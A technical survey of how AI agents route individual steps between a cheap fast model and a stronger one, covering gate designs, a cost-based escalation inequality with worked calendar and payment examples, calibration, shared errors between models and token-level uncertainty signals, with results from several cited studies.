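# Escalating consequential agent steps from fast models to stronger reasoners

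## How an agent divides its steps between two models

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a web search, a file editor or a calendar. The model reads the goal and the history so far, then writes a message that usually ends in a tool call. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the history. This loop repeats until the model submits its work or the budget runs out. A *step* is one model call in the loop, and a *trajectory* is the full sequence of steps with their reasoning, actions and results.

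An agent can use different models at different steps of its loop. In the designs described here, a cheap *fast model* handles most steps and a more capable *strong model* handles the rest. Passing a step to the strong model is called *escalation*, and the component that decides when to escalate is the *gate*. A gate can be a fixed rule, a small trained classifier or the fast model itself.

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) gives the example request "find my meeting and move it if the room is unavailable". The agent first searches the calendar. If it finds two events that fit, such as a budget review and a call with a supplier, it has to work out which one the user means before checking the room. If the room is unavailable, the agent changes the calendar, and everyone invited gets a notice. This one request involves a harmless search, an ambiguous choice and an action that other people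 will see.

### Why not use one model throughout

Running the strong model everywhere is expensive. *AgentRouter* (2026) puts frontier models at $15–30 per million output tokens and the smallest useful ones at $0.05–0.20. An agent multiplies the gap because each request triggers many calls, and each call includes the accumulated history. Long reasoning also raises the cost of using any one model. In *Ares*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran the open model gpt-oss-20b on the retail customer-service tasks of TAU-Bench, a test of tool-using agents. At low reasoning effort, it completed 35.0% of the tasks and used 25,000 reasoning tokens. At high effort, it completed 54.8% and used about 1,007,000, roughly 40 times as many.

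A fast model on its own is unreliable on long tasks because small error rates compound. If each step had an independent 95% chance of being right and any error were fatal, a 20-step task would succeed only 36% of the time. In real tasks, only some errors are fatal. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 grade 2,411 steps that a mid-sized model took in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. GPT-5.2 marked 856 steps incorrect, more than a third. The incorrect steps included going in circles, which only wastes a move, but picking up the wrong object can ruin the whole episode.

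Errors also carry over to later steps. If the fast model picks the supplier call when the user meant the budget review, the agent can check the room and change the calendar correctly but do both for the wrong meeting.

### From whole queries to single steps

The first systems to exploit the price gap chose a model for a whole question. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent each query down a list of models and stopped at the first answer that a small trained scorer rated reliable. On a set of financial headlines, this beat GPT-4's accuracy by 1.5 points at a fifth of its cost. The better-known figure of up to 98% savings comes from a different operating point, as *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained a router on human votes between pairs of chatbots to predict, before either model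 had answered, whether the strong one would win. To recover half the quality gap between Mixtral and GPT-4, random routing needed 3.66 times as many GPT-4 calls as their best router on open-ended conversations, but only 1.41 times as many on exam questions. *BudgetMLAgent* (2024) was an early example of step-level escalation in agents. It called a stronger model for a step when the cheaper one kept producing malformed output or repeating an action. *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2025) routed the individual steps of a reasoning problem, and several papers in 2026 did the same for agents that use tools.

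### When the gate decides

*Query-level routing* picks one model before the task starts and uses it throughout. For the calendar request, the router has only eleven words and no search results, so it cannot detect that two events match. Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) point out in *R2V Agent* that difficulty shifts mid-task, after a tool fails or returns a truncated result. Younesi compared query-level routing with a step-level gate on 100 scripted tasks, with the strong model taking 30% of the actions under both. The query-level router completed 57 tasks and the step-level gate 69. Escalating steps at random completed 60, so much of the query-level router's shortfall may come from choosing a model before the task starts rather than from choosing poorly.

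*Step-level routing* chooses between the two models at every step. The gate can choose from the history alone, before the fast model has produced anything. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TwinRouterBench*, trained a simple logistic classifier to do this and tested it on 100 software-repair tasks. The routed agent solved 75 of them for $25.66 in model fees, while Claude Opus 4.6 without routing solved 74 for $54.73. The tasks came from only two Python projects and were not a random sample, so the saving may not carry over to other code.

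In a *cascade*, the small model proposes an action before the system decides whether to use the large model. In the ReDAct system, the small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action, and a gate measures how uncertain the model was while writing that action. If the uncertainty is low, the system executes the action. Otherwise, the large model makes the decision before anything is executed. Deferring about 15% of decisions to the large model could match the performance of the large model working alone.

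The cascade has to run the fast model even when it discards the attempt, but this gives the gate a concrete proposed call to inspect. For a calendar change, the gate can check the event, the new time and the setting that notifies attendees, while a router that chooses beforehand has to predict that the change is coming. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes an intermediate approach in which the working model hands off partway through its reasoning.

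The fast model can also decide when to consult the stronger one. With Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, for instance, the fast model calls the stronger model as it would any other tool. No separate mechanism monitors the fast model, so it gets no help when it fails to detect its own confusion.

### What the strong model does once called

In the narrowest arrangement, the strong model supplies one action and the fast model then resumes. ReDAct works this way. Its large model reasons from scratch, and the system accepts the resulting action without a further check. In the calendar case, the strong model would pick the budget review, and the fast model would then check the room and make the change.

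In a takeover, the strong model does the rest of the task. This protects the later steps from the fast model's mistakes, but the strong model also does easy steps that the fast model could have done for much less money.

In the lightest option, the strong model gives advice and the fast model still makes every call. For example, the strong model might write that the user organised the budget review and probably means that one. Advice requires little output from the strong model (Anthropic gives a typical length of 400 to 700 tokens), but the fast model can misread or ignore it.

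*System Switch* (2026) implements versions of all these roles in the video game Doom, where a fast "actor" issues commands and a slower "thinker" steps in when the actor seems unsure or stuck. In the basic version, the thinker's command overrides the actor's. One variant only adds the thinker's thought to the actor's input. Another keeps the thinker's plan in force until the actor's software reports it finished or impossible, the player takes a burst of damage, or 45 seconds pass. The game does not pause during escalation, so escalating uses up game time as well as money.

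### One model at two speeds

The same model can serve as both the fast and the strong one, because many current models can either answer at once or reason at length first. *HRBench* (2026) defines this *thinking mode* as a control that sets how many tokens the model may use for reasoning before it answers. An agent can then escalate a single step by raising that limit. *Think Fast and Slow* (2026) has the agent choose among four levels at each step, the lowest of which is an instinctive response with no real reasoning.

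Staying with one model lets an agent reuse earlier computation. The model's intermediate computations on the task history are kept in a cache, so at the next step it processes only the new text. A different model cannot use that cache and must process the history from the start. In the TwinRouterBench price list, writing text to the top tier's cache costs 12.5 times as much as reading it back. An agent that switches between models on a long task can therefore lose part of its savings.

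Yang, Hou and colleagues built their Ares system on this idea. A small router with 1.7 billion parameters reads the history and predicts the lowest reasoning effort sufficient for the next step. On the retail tasks, Ares matched the 54.8% success rate of constant high effort with about 35% fewer reasoning tokens. After further training with reinforcement learning, it reached 58.5% with 53% fewer. More effort does not always help. On the benchmark's airline tasks, constant medium effort scored 42% and constant high effort 38%, though this is a difference of only two tasks out of 50.

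In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) let the model choose between reasoning first and acting directly. They start from the idea that a plan from one step can support several later ones. For example, once the agent has worked out that "my meeting" is the budget review, it can look up the room without reasoning again. Across four benchmarks, a 9-billion-parameter model trained on this principle used 32% to 80% fewer reasoning tokens than one with standard training, at comparable success. Extra reasoning cannot supply knowledge the model lacks, so a larger model may still be worth its price when a step requires that knowledge.

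### Likely to go wrong, or costly if it does

All these designs need a way to choose which steps go to the strong model, and either of two properties can justify choosing a step. *Failure probability* is the chance that the fast model's proposed step is wrong. *Consequence* is how much harm a wrong step would do, including whether anyone can undo it. The calendar request can produce all four combinations of high or low failure probability and high or low consequence.

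| Failure probability | Consequence | Step in the calendar task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Search this afternoon's events. The call is simple, and a bad search costs one more search. |
| High | Low | Open one of the two matching events to check its room. The guess may well be wrong, but reading the wrong entry changes nothing. |
| Low | High | Move the budget review after the user has confirmed the event and the new time. The model only has to copy the details, but a slip sends a wrong notice to everyone invited. |
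| High | High | Move a meeting while both events still fit and the user has named no new time. The model must guess twice, and the guesses go out to other people. |

How consequential a step is depends on the whole call, not just the tool. Adding a private event and moving a shared one both write to the same calendar, but only moving the shared one affects other people. It also depends on later steps, since opening the wrong event is harmless until the agent assumes it is the right one and moves it.

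A gate that estimates only the probability of failure cannot distinguish the simple search from the confirmed move, since both look easy. Much of the literature calls this estimate "risk". In the R2V system, for example, "residual risk" is the probability that the fast model will fail the task if it continues, and the training objective penalizes every failure equally. A fuller rule would weigh the probability and harm of a mistake against the cost of running the strong model.

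### Scores, thresholds and calibration

Most gates compute a number for each step and escalate the step if that number is above a *threshold*. Otherwise, the fast model proceeds. Lowering the threshold catches more mistakes but requires more strong-model calls.

One way to set the threshold is to choose how often the agent should call the large model. Piatrashyn and colleagues fixed an average number of calls per episode, then picked the threshold that came closest to that number on a set of recorded episodes. This method needs only a score that ranks the steps sensibly. The agent meets the target only approximately, because once the large model has acted, the small model faces situations that the recordings did not contain.

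The usual measure of that order is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen failed step has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ALFWorld test had 856 incorrect and 1,555 correct steps. The gate's best signal was the small model's average uncertainty over each word fragment of its action, which ranked 71% of the pairs correctly. The same measure taken over the model's written reasoning ranked 60% correctly. Some of the errors occur because a model can be confidently wrong.

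The other way to set the threshold is to derive it from costs, which requires accurate failure probabilities. A gate has good *calibration* if, for example, about 10% of the steps it gives a 10% chance of failure do fail. If 30% of them fail, the gate is overconfident in the fast model and lets through steps it should have escalated. If only 2% fail, it is underconfident and escalates steps unnecessarily. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) finds the same two errors in models that must choose between acting and passing a decision to a human.

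A well-calibrated gate can still be bad at ranking steps by risk. For example, a gate that assigns every step the average failure rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. In Younesi's results on 52 test tasks, a gate that used only the model's token-level uncertainty came close to this case. It had the smallest calibration error of the versions tested, 0.078 on a scale where 0 is perfect, but its AUROC was 0.565, barely better than chance. The full gate had a higher AUROC, 0.829, but a larger calibration error, 0.212.

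Neither measure weights failures by their consequences. Suppose ten steps fail, of which nine are searches and one sends a notice to the wrong attendees. A gate that scores the nine searches above every successful step, but the notice below every successful step, still has an AUROC of 0.9.

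## When escalating a step is worth the cost

To account for consequences, a gate needs four numbers for each step. Two are probabilities: *b*, the chance that the fast model's action is right, and *q*, the chance that the strong model's would be. The other two are amounts of money: *L*, the loss from a wrong action, and *γ*, the cost of escalating, which includes the strong model's fee, the charge for rereading the task history and the delay to the user.

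If the agent goes ahead with the fast model's action, its expected loss is (1 − b)L. If it escalates, it pays γ for certain and still has an expected loss of (1 − q)L, because the strong model can be wrong too. Escalating is the cheaper choice when γ + (1 − q)L < (1 − b)L, which simplifies to:

(q − b)L > γ

The left side is the gain in the chance of acting correctly, multiplied by the stakes, L. Dividing by L gives a threshold for the fast model's chance of being right, b. Escalation is worth the cost when b < q − γ/L. Nadeem Shaikh derives the condition in this form in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*. As L grows, γ/L shrinks and the threshold rises towards q.

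### Three steps worked through

Suppose escalating costs $0.02, the price of 800 output tokens at $25 per million. The agent has to look up a room, make a payment, and guess which of two calendar entries to open first. The probabilities and losses in this example are invented.

| Step | b | q | L | Value of escalating, (q − b)L | Threshold, q − γ/L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a room | 0.97 | 0.99 | $0.10 | $0.002 | 0.79 | Keep the fast model's action |
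| Make a payment | 0.97 | 0.99 | $500 | $10 | 0.98996 | Escalate |
| Guess which entry to open | 0.60 | 0.90 | $0.05 | $0.015 | 0.50 | Keep the fast model's action |

The fast model's confidence is the same for the lookup and the payment, but only the payment is worth escalating. Two extra percentage points of reliability are worth $10 on the payment and a fifth of a cent on the lookup. On the guess, the strong model would remove three quarters of the fast model's errors, but escalating would cost more than it saves because those errors cost so little.

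No cut-off based only on the fast model's confidence produces these three decisions. A cut-off high enough to escalate the payment also escalates the guess and the lookup, since the lookup has the same confidence as the payment, 0.97. A cut-off between 0.60 and 0.97 escalates only the guess. The agent then spends $0.02 to save $0.015, and leaves the payment to the fast model, with an expected loss of $15 instead of the strong model's $5.

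By the same inequality, escalation is worth its cost when the loss exceeds γ/(q − b). This break-even loss is $1 for the lookup and the payment, and about 7 cents for the guess. The five-cent loss for the guess assumes that the agent notices a wrong entry before it moves the meeting.

### Thresholds that assume a perfect helper

The inequality extends a 1970 result by C. K. Chow, who studied classifiers that may decline to classify an input. If an error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, *Chow's rule* is to decline whenever the probability of the most likely class is at most 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the classifier should answer only if the most likely class has a probability above 80%.

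Chow's rule is the escalation rule with q = 1 and c = γ/L. It counts only c as the cost of declining, which assumes that whoever takes over the case never makes a mistake. The cost can vary by input, as in the version in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so the rule can already handle steps with different consequences.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a model should hand a decision to a human when its chance of being right falls below 1 − c_l/c_w, where c_l is the cost of the human's time and c_w is the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as the human's time, the threshold is 75%. The formula assumes the human is always right, which is reasonable in that setting because the correct answer is defined as the one the human prefers.

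The assumption that the helper will succeed is harder to defend when the helper is another model. R2V, a system by Hemadri and colleagues, escalates when the estimated chance of failure reaches (c_LLM − c_SLM)/κ, where c_LLM and c_SLM are the costs of the large and small models and κ is the penalty for a failure. Since the chance of failure is 1 − b, this is again the rule b < 1 − γ/L. R2V's training labels also don't account for whether the large model would have succeeded, because they mark every step of any episode that the small model failed.

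Setting q to 1, as if the helper were perfect, raises the threshold by 1 minus the true q. For example, if b is 0.6, the true q is 0.7 and L is $0.10, escalating is worth one cent, which is less than its price of two cents. With q set to 1, the gate calculates a value of four cents and escalates.

### Escalating partway through an answer

The inequality describes a single decision, but a model writes its answer one token at a time, and evidence about whether the answer will be right accumulates as it writes. Shaikh therefore treats escalation as a problem in *optimal stopping*, the mathematics of when to stop gathering information and act.

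After each token, the software reads a signal such as the *entropy* of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many continuations look plausible. It uses the signals so far to update B, its estimate of the probability that the finished answer will be right. Converting entropy into this probability requires a statistical model fitted to earlier answers that were marked right or wrong.

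The simplest policy compares escalating now with finishing the answer locally. If n tokens remain and each costs κ, the threshold is q − γ/L + nκ/L. It is highest at the start, when the fast model has the whole answer to write, and falls to q − γ/L at the end.

This policy doesn't account for the value of waiting. In Shaikh's simulation, a wrong answer costs 1, escalating costs 0.15 and the strong model is right 90% of the time, so escalating has a total expected cost of 0.25. Suppose the agent's belief that its local answer is right is 0.7. Keeping that answer has an expected cost of 0.30, so escalating is better than answering now. Suppose also that generating one more token, at a cost of 0.002, would move the belief to 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability. At 0.9 the agent would keep its answer, with an expected cost of 0.10, and at 0.5 it would escalate, with an expected cost of 0.25. Including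 the token, waiting has an expected cost of 0.177, which makes it the best of the three options. The expected belief is still 0.7, but waiting helps because the agent can keep its answer if the belief rises and escalate if it falls.

The full solution works backwards from the last token, where it compares the cost of escalating with the expected cost of a wrong local answer. At each earlier token, it compares the cost of escalating now with the cost of generating one more token and then making the best decision. Shaikh proves that the best policy is always a threshold on B, but the threshold can move in either direction over time. A higher cost per token favours escalating early, while more informative tokens favour waiting.

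When each token cost 0.002, the computed threshold rose slowly from 0.02 to 0.08 over a 40-token answer, then jumped to 0.75 at the last token, when no more evidence could arrive. When tokens cost ten times as much, the threshold stayed near 1 for the first 20 tokens, fell to about 0.20 near token 37 and rose to about 0.30 by token 39.

An agent can wait in this way only while nothing irreversible happens. Shaikh's model penalizes an error once, when the answer is final. In the calendar task, the agent can collect evidence at little risk by reasoning further or opening both entries. Once it is about to send the notice, waiting has no further value and the plain threshold q − γ/L applies.

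### What a poor estimate costs

A gate uses an estimate of B, and Shaikh bounds the excess cost of errors in that estimate. An error changes the decision only if the true belief and the estimate lie on opposite sides of the threshold. If the threshold is at the break-even point, the true belief is then no further from break-even than the size of the error, so the wrong decision costs at most L times that error. The average excess cost is therefore at most L times the average error. Hemadri and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for R2V, with κ in place of L.

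Accurate probabilities matter most on the steps with the largest consequences. For the $500 payment, an average error of one percentage point can cost up to $5 extra per decision, which is 250 times the price of escalating. For the lookup, the same error can cost at most a tenth of a cent.

This simple bound holds only at the break-even threshold. Shaikh retracts an earlier claim that it held for any threshold and gives a counterexample. With the costs above and a threshold of 0.5, an estimate of 0.51 is only 0.02 above a true belief of 0.49, but it leads the agent to keep an answer with an expected cost of 0.51 instead of escalating for 0.25. The error therefore adds 0.26 to the expected cost.

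The error in the bound is also stricter than calibration error. It measures how far the gate's estimate is from the best estimate the signals allow, and that distance can be large even for a well-calibrated gate if it ranks steps poorly. Shaikh recommends the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), because it penalises both poor calibration and poor ranking.

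Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule, but the simulation only partly supports this. It covers 40,000 artificial queries, and the fast model answers 60% of them correctly. The last column below adds the cost of errors to the cost of computing.

| Policy | Accuracy | Computing cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model only | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
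| Strong model only | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Finish the answer, then decide (tuned) | 95.9% | 0.140 | 0.181 |
| Simple threshold that ignores the value of waiting | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| One constant threshold (tuned) | 95.8% | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

The last three policies use the same beliefs and differ only in their decision rule. The simple threshold starts at 0.83, well above the initial belief of 0.60, and escalated 62% of the queries at the first token. A tuned constant threshold did almost as well as the full theory.

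Calibration mattered too. When Shaikh gave 30% of the fast model's failures the signals of a success, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, so the gate escalated less often just when more escalation was needed. The accuracies above 90% deserve no weight, as Shaikh acknowledges, because the simulated strong model is as reliable on hard queries as on easy ones, which real models are not.

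### The test on two code models

Shaikh also tried the method on real models, using the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder as the fast model and the 7-billion-parameter version as the strong one. Both attempted 257 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, graded by unit tests. The fast model solved 62.3% and the strong model 80.9%.

The gate stopped the fast model as soon as the belief fell below a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it escalated 37% of the problems, on average 29% of the way through the answer, and reached 74.7% accuracy. The two models together generated 2% fewer tokens than the fast model alone, because abandoning answers early saved slightly more tokens than the strong model added. A gate that escalated only after the fast model had finished its answer needed 41% more tokens than the fast model alone to reach 75% accuracy.

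That count gives tokens from the 7B and 1.5B models equal weight and leaves out the text the strong model has to read, so the saving in money could be much smaller.

Shaikh had published three predictions before running the test:

- The method would give higher accuracy at equal cost than both a query-level router and a gate that waits for the finished answer. It beat the second, and the test did not include a query-level router.
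- The belief would separate successes from failures better as the answer progressed. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.76, with a plateau in the middle, where wrong answers often looked confident.
- The advantage would shrink as calibration error grew. Shaikh did not test this on real models, so it is neither confirmed nor refuted.

The test used a constant threshold, so it did not evaluate the changing schedule that is the main theoretical result. It also involved only one pair of models and one run, with no tool calls. It does support the idea that a gate can detect some failures before the fast model finishes.

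### When both models fail on the same steps

The totals from this test also show how often the two models' errors coincided.

| | Strong model right | Strong model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model right | 154 | 6 |
| Fast model wrong | 54 | 43 |

Both models failed on 43 of the 257 problems, compared with about 18 expected if their errors had been independent. No gate could therefore have raised the number solved above 214, or 83.3%.

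The strong model's reliability therefore depends heavily on whether the fast model succeeds. It solved 96% of the problems that the fast model solved, but only 56% of those that the fast model failed. A gate that sets q to the overall average of 81% will be wrong for both groups. Assume, for simplicity, that the two rates hold at every level of confidence. Escalating a problem with b = 0.3 then raises the chance of success by 0.38, not the 0.51 that the average implies. For confident steps, the average understates the benefit. With q fixed at 0.81, the gate never escalates a step with b above 0.81, however large the loss, although escalating still raises the chance of success until b reaches about 0.94. The steps between 0.81 and 0.94 include the confident but high-stakes ones that a consequence-aware rule is supposed to catch.

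*Signed Rescue Routing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this into the gate's target. Escalating changes the outcome only when the strong model corrects an error (a *rescue*) or replaces a right answer with a wrong one (a *harm*). The chance of a rescue minus the chance of a harm equals q − b. The paper proves that, for a fixed number of escalations, choosing the cases with the largest difference gives the highest expected accuracy, because swapping a chosen case for one with a larger expected gain can only help. If losses differ between steps, the same argument applies to (q − b)L.

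*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) proves a formula for cascades that measures the damage from shared errors. A cascade's error rate equals the rate under random escalation, minus the covariance between escalating and the fast model being wrong, plus the covariance between escalating and the stronger model being wrong. Zellinger and Thomson expect the second covariance to be tiny in practice, but on Shaikh's 257 problems it would be 0.095, against 0.235 for the first, if a gate escalated exactly the fast model's failures. Shared errors would then cancel about two fifths of the gate's advantage over random escalation.

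Shared errors also make a second cheap model a weak check on the confident mistakes that a gate lets through. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies JEV, a cheap commercial model that grades texts and returns only a verdict with probabilities. It cites Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that three other low-priced models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

### When the fast model's confidence is enough

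Many systems skip the extra work of estimating q for every step and look only at the fast model's confidence. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta et al., 2023) works out when this does no harm. Its optimal rule for two classifiers is to escalate when q − b exceeds a fixed cost, which is the inequality above with the same L for every input. Confidence alone works equally well if sorting the inputs by b gives the same order as sorting them by b − q, for example when the second model is equally reliable on every input. Chow's rule is the special case in which the second model is always right.

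They identify three situations in which confidence alone can fail, and tested each with image classifiers:

- **The second model is a specialist.** They trained it on all the dog pictures in the ImageNet collection and only a few per cent of the rest. A gate that used the first model's confidence sent it difficult pictures of other things, which it handled worse. When they trained the second model on everything, taking its confidence into account added little.
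- **The labels are random.** For some classes in another image set, they assigned training labels at random. Neither model could do better than chance there, but the first model's low confidence kept triggering escalations.
- **The test data differ from the training data.** They trained both models with few examples of some classes and tested them with all classes equally common. The larger model coped better with the rare classes, which the smaller model's confidence did not reveal.

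In all three situations, a small network did better than the first model's confidence alone. It read the first model's output probabilities and predicted how much the second model would improve on them. However, the network could overfit its training data. It also has nothing to learn beyond the first model's confidence if the second model's errors follow no predictable pattern.

These were image classifiers, but agents face a close parallel to the random labels. If the user asks to move "my meeting" without giving a new time, the fast model's uncertainty is justified, and the strong model can't determine the time either. Both b and q are low, so escalating helps little, however high the stakes, and the agent needs to ask the user.

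### When the stronger model does worse

If q is below b, escalating costs money and makes the outcome worse. This can happen even when the step goes to a larger or more expensive model. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) tested eight models on five collections of tool-calling tasks. On 12,282 test queries, GPT-5.4 made the correct tool call 81.3% of the time and the cheaper GPT-5.3-chat 82.3%. GPT-5-mini scored 77.3% and the smaller GPT-5-nano 79.2%, at less than a quarter of mini's cost per query. The paper attributes GPT-5.4's shortfall to long reasoning that sometimes corrupted the format of the call, and mini's to its tendency to reword arguments.

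Choosing the cheapest correct model for each query would have reached 89.4% accuracy, so the models often failed on different queries. A gate that learned which queries each model handles well could be more accurate than any single model, while escalating in a fixed order from small to large could lower accuracy at some stages. On a separate validation set, all eight models failed on 9.7% of the queries, so choosing a different model could not have helped there.

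The scoring compared each call with a reference answer instead of executing it, so some of these failures may be acceptable calls that differ from the reference. The collections also contained mistakes, and the team corrected 27% of the entries in one of them. The one-point gap at the top could depend on such details. Even so, the gap is reason enough to measure q on the agent's own tasks before building a gate that assumes the expensive model is better.

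When losses are large, misjudging which model is better becomes expensive. Suppose the fast model is right on 97% of $500 payments and the strong model on only 95%. Each escalation adds $10 in expected losses, but a gate designed as if the strong model were always right would escalate every payment.

### When nobody knows the loss

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that error costs are usually unknown in practice, and instead limits how often the classifier may abstain. Li and colleagues set a tolerance for lost accuracy, using about 100 labelled examples to choose a threshold that should keep the cascade within two percentage points of the strong model. Using a cautious lower bound on accuracy instead of the measured average cut the risk of missing this target from about 45% to about 5%. However, an accuracy tolerance gives a wrong payment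 the same weight as a wrong lookup.

Zellinger and Thomson estimate the dollar cost of a mistake, using medical diagnosis as an example. They take an average malpractice payout of $500,000 and estimate that one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, which gives about $333 per error. This figure is the doctor's expected legal bill and leaves out the harm to the patient, which is probably the larger part of the loss. An agent's designer can make the same mistake by counting only the costs that fall on the company running the agent.

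A rough estimate of the loss from an error is often enough. In the payment example, the break-even loss is $1, so the decision is the same whether a wrong payment costs $10 or $10,000. Zellinger and Thomson recommend checking a range of values like this, or treating the loss as a random quantity. If the loss does not depend on which model makes the error, only its average enters the inequality. That average can be hard to estimate when a rare disaster accounts for most of it.

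If errors at every step would cause large losses, it may be better to use the stronger model throughout than to decide which steps to escalate. On the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark, Zellinger and Thomson found that the large model alone generally beat a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10, ignoring delay. The exception was a cascade whose small model, Llama 3.1 405B, was unusually good at judging its own answers. That cascade beat the large model at error costs of up to $10,000, but Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers, which may have inflated the result. The test set had only 250 problems, and every error was assigned the same cost. An agent that mixes low-stakes lookups with high-stakes payments has more to gain from choosing a model for each step.

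For some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, no value of L may seem large enough. As L grows without limit, γ stops mattering and the inequality reduces to q > b, which selects the model more likely to be right. Acting on that model's answer can still be a bad idea, but the inequality only compares two models and has no term for asking someone or not acting at all. For example, the $500 payment still carries an expected loss of $5 after escalation. If asking the user to confirm took a dollar's worth of time and caught nine in ten errors, the expected loss would fall to $1.50, including the user's time.

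## Predicting that the fast model will get a step wrong

The escalation rule needs an estimate of b, the chance that the fast model's action is right. A gate can base that estimate on the probabilities the model gave to its own words, on repeated attempts at the same step, on a separate check of the proposed action, or on the history of the run. These signals take very different amounts of compute and fail in different situations.

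### Token probabilities and entropy

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Piatrashyn and colleagues use these probabilities to compute three scores for a proposed action of L tokens. In the formulas below, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token the model wrote, and Hᵢ is the entropy at that position, −Σ p log p over the vocabulary. Higher scores mean more uncertainty.

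| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability | −Σ log pᵢ |
| Perplexity | −(1/L) Σ log pᵢ |
| Mean token entropy | (1/L) Σ Hᵢ |

Strictly, the second formula gives the logarithm of perplexity, but the logarithm ranks steps in the same order.

Suppose the fast model writes "open event 2" as three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.55, and the other calendar event has the remaining 0.45 at the third token. The sequence score, which is the sum of −log p over the tokens, is 0.63, and the average is 0.21. If the tool requires 30 more tokens of routine formatting, each with probability 0.99, the sequence score rises to 0.93 and the average falls to 0.03, though the choice between the events is no harder. Entropy, unlike both scores, takes the rejected options into account. At the token that selects the event, entropy is 0.69 whichever event the model picks, while −log p is 0.60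 for event 2 and 0.80 for the other.

ReDAct avoids much of the length problem by prompting the model to copy one line from a list of allowed commands. An email has no fixed wording, so a low probability may only mean that there were several good ways to phrase it.

These scores take almost no extra computation, since the model computes the probabilities anyway. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) counts the extra tokens each signal needs per agent step on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. Probability and entropy need none. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the answer "True" when asked afterwards whether its action was right. For one agent, this took 7,559 extra tokens when the model had to reread the history, about as many as the step itself, but only 33 when the history was cached.

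The gate needs the probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide in full. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tests only open-weight models for this reason.

A low score means that the model gave one option a much higher probability than the others, but that option can still be wrong. *AlphaDiana* (2026) measured entropy in agents working on mathematics and science questions and found long runs with low average entropy that ended in wrong answers. Entropy often fell after a tool returned its result, whether or not the final answer was right.

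### Disagreement between repeated attempts

A gate can also have the fast model attempt the same step several times and measure how much the attempts differ. *Semantic entropy* groups attempts that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the group sizes. If three of five attempts open the budget review and two open the supplier call, the semantic entropy is 0.67. If all five agree, it is zero.

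Grouping equivalent actions is harder than grouping equivalent sentences. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that whether two browsing actions are equivalent depends on the agent's goal, so the standard language models for comparing meanings are not enough. Two different links may open the same page, while two calendar calls that differ by one digit book different hours.

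Each attempt also requires another generation, and the evidence so far suggests that the extra attempts add little. Piatrashyn and colleagues tested twelve scores based on repeated samples, and the best had an AUROC of 0.671, below the 0.710 of mean token entropy. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) found no clear advantage for semantic entropy over the best score computed from a single sample.

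### Checking the action and the run so far

A *verifier* is a separate component that scores a proposed action. Hemadri and colleagues wrote a rule-based verifier for each of R2V's three benchmarks, all of which run on an ordinary processor. The verifier for Python code runs the code against a quick test and checks its structure. The one for household tasks scores a command using the last observation, the command's type, its overlap with the goal and any repetition. The verifier for terminal work searches the output for signs of success or failure, such as "command not found".

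The verifiers varied greatly in quality. When Hemadri and colleagues averaged the scores over each run, the code verifier separated successful from failed runs with an AUROC of 0.856 and the household verifier with about 0.78. A terminal command can run correctly without contributing to the task, and the terminal verifier scored 0.508, close to guessing.

A trained language model can also predict whether the fast model will get a step wrong, but this requires another model call per step and may not work well with models other than those it was trained on. *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* tested a router whose verifier was trained on solutions from Qwen mathematics models. With Gemma models, the router averaged 43.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, while the larger Gemma model alone scored 44.9% with almost the same amount of computation.

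Using the history of the run takes very little computation, because software can count the steps taken, repeated actions and failed tool calls directly from the log. But these signs often appear after the damage. Piatrashyn and colleagues saw the small model's uncertainty rise late in failing household runs, as the model went further down a bad path. *Last Step Matters* concludes that early uncertainty cannot predict failure in long-running agents. A gate that detects a loop at step 30 can still save the remaining moves, but it cannot take back a notice the agent sent at step 5.

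### ReDAct: one score and one threshold

ReDAct calls the small model twice at each step, first for written reasoning and then for a command. The gate computes one of the three token scores over the command alone and escalates the step if the score is above the threshold.

GPT-5.2 graded 2,411 ALFWorld steps from 100 runs with Qwen3-80B, and Piatrashyn and colleagues used those graded steps to decide to score only the command.

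| Score | AUROC on the action | AUROC on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| Sequence probability | 0.704 | 0.682 |
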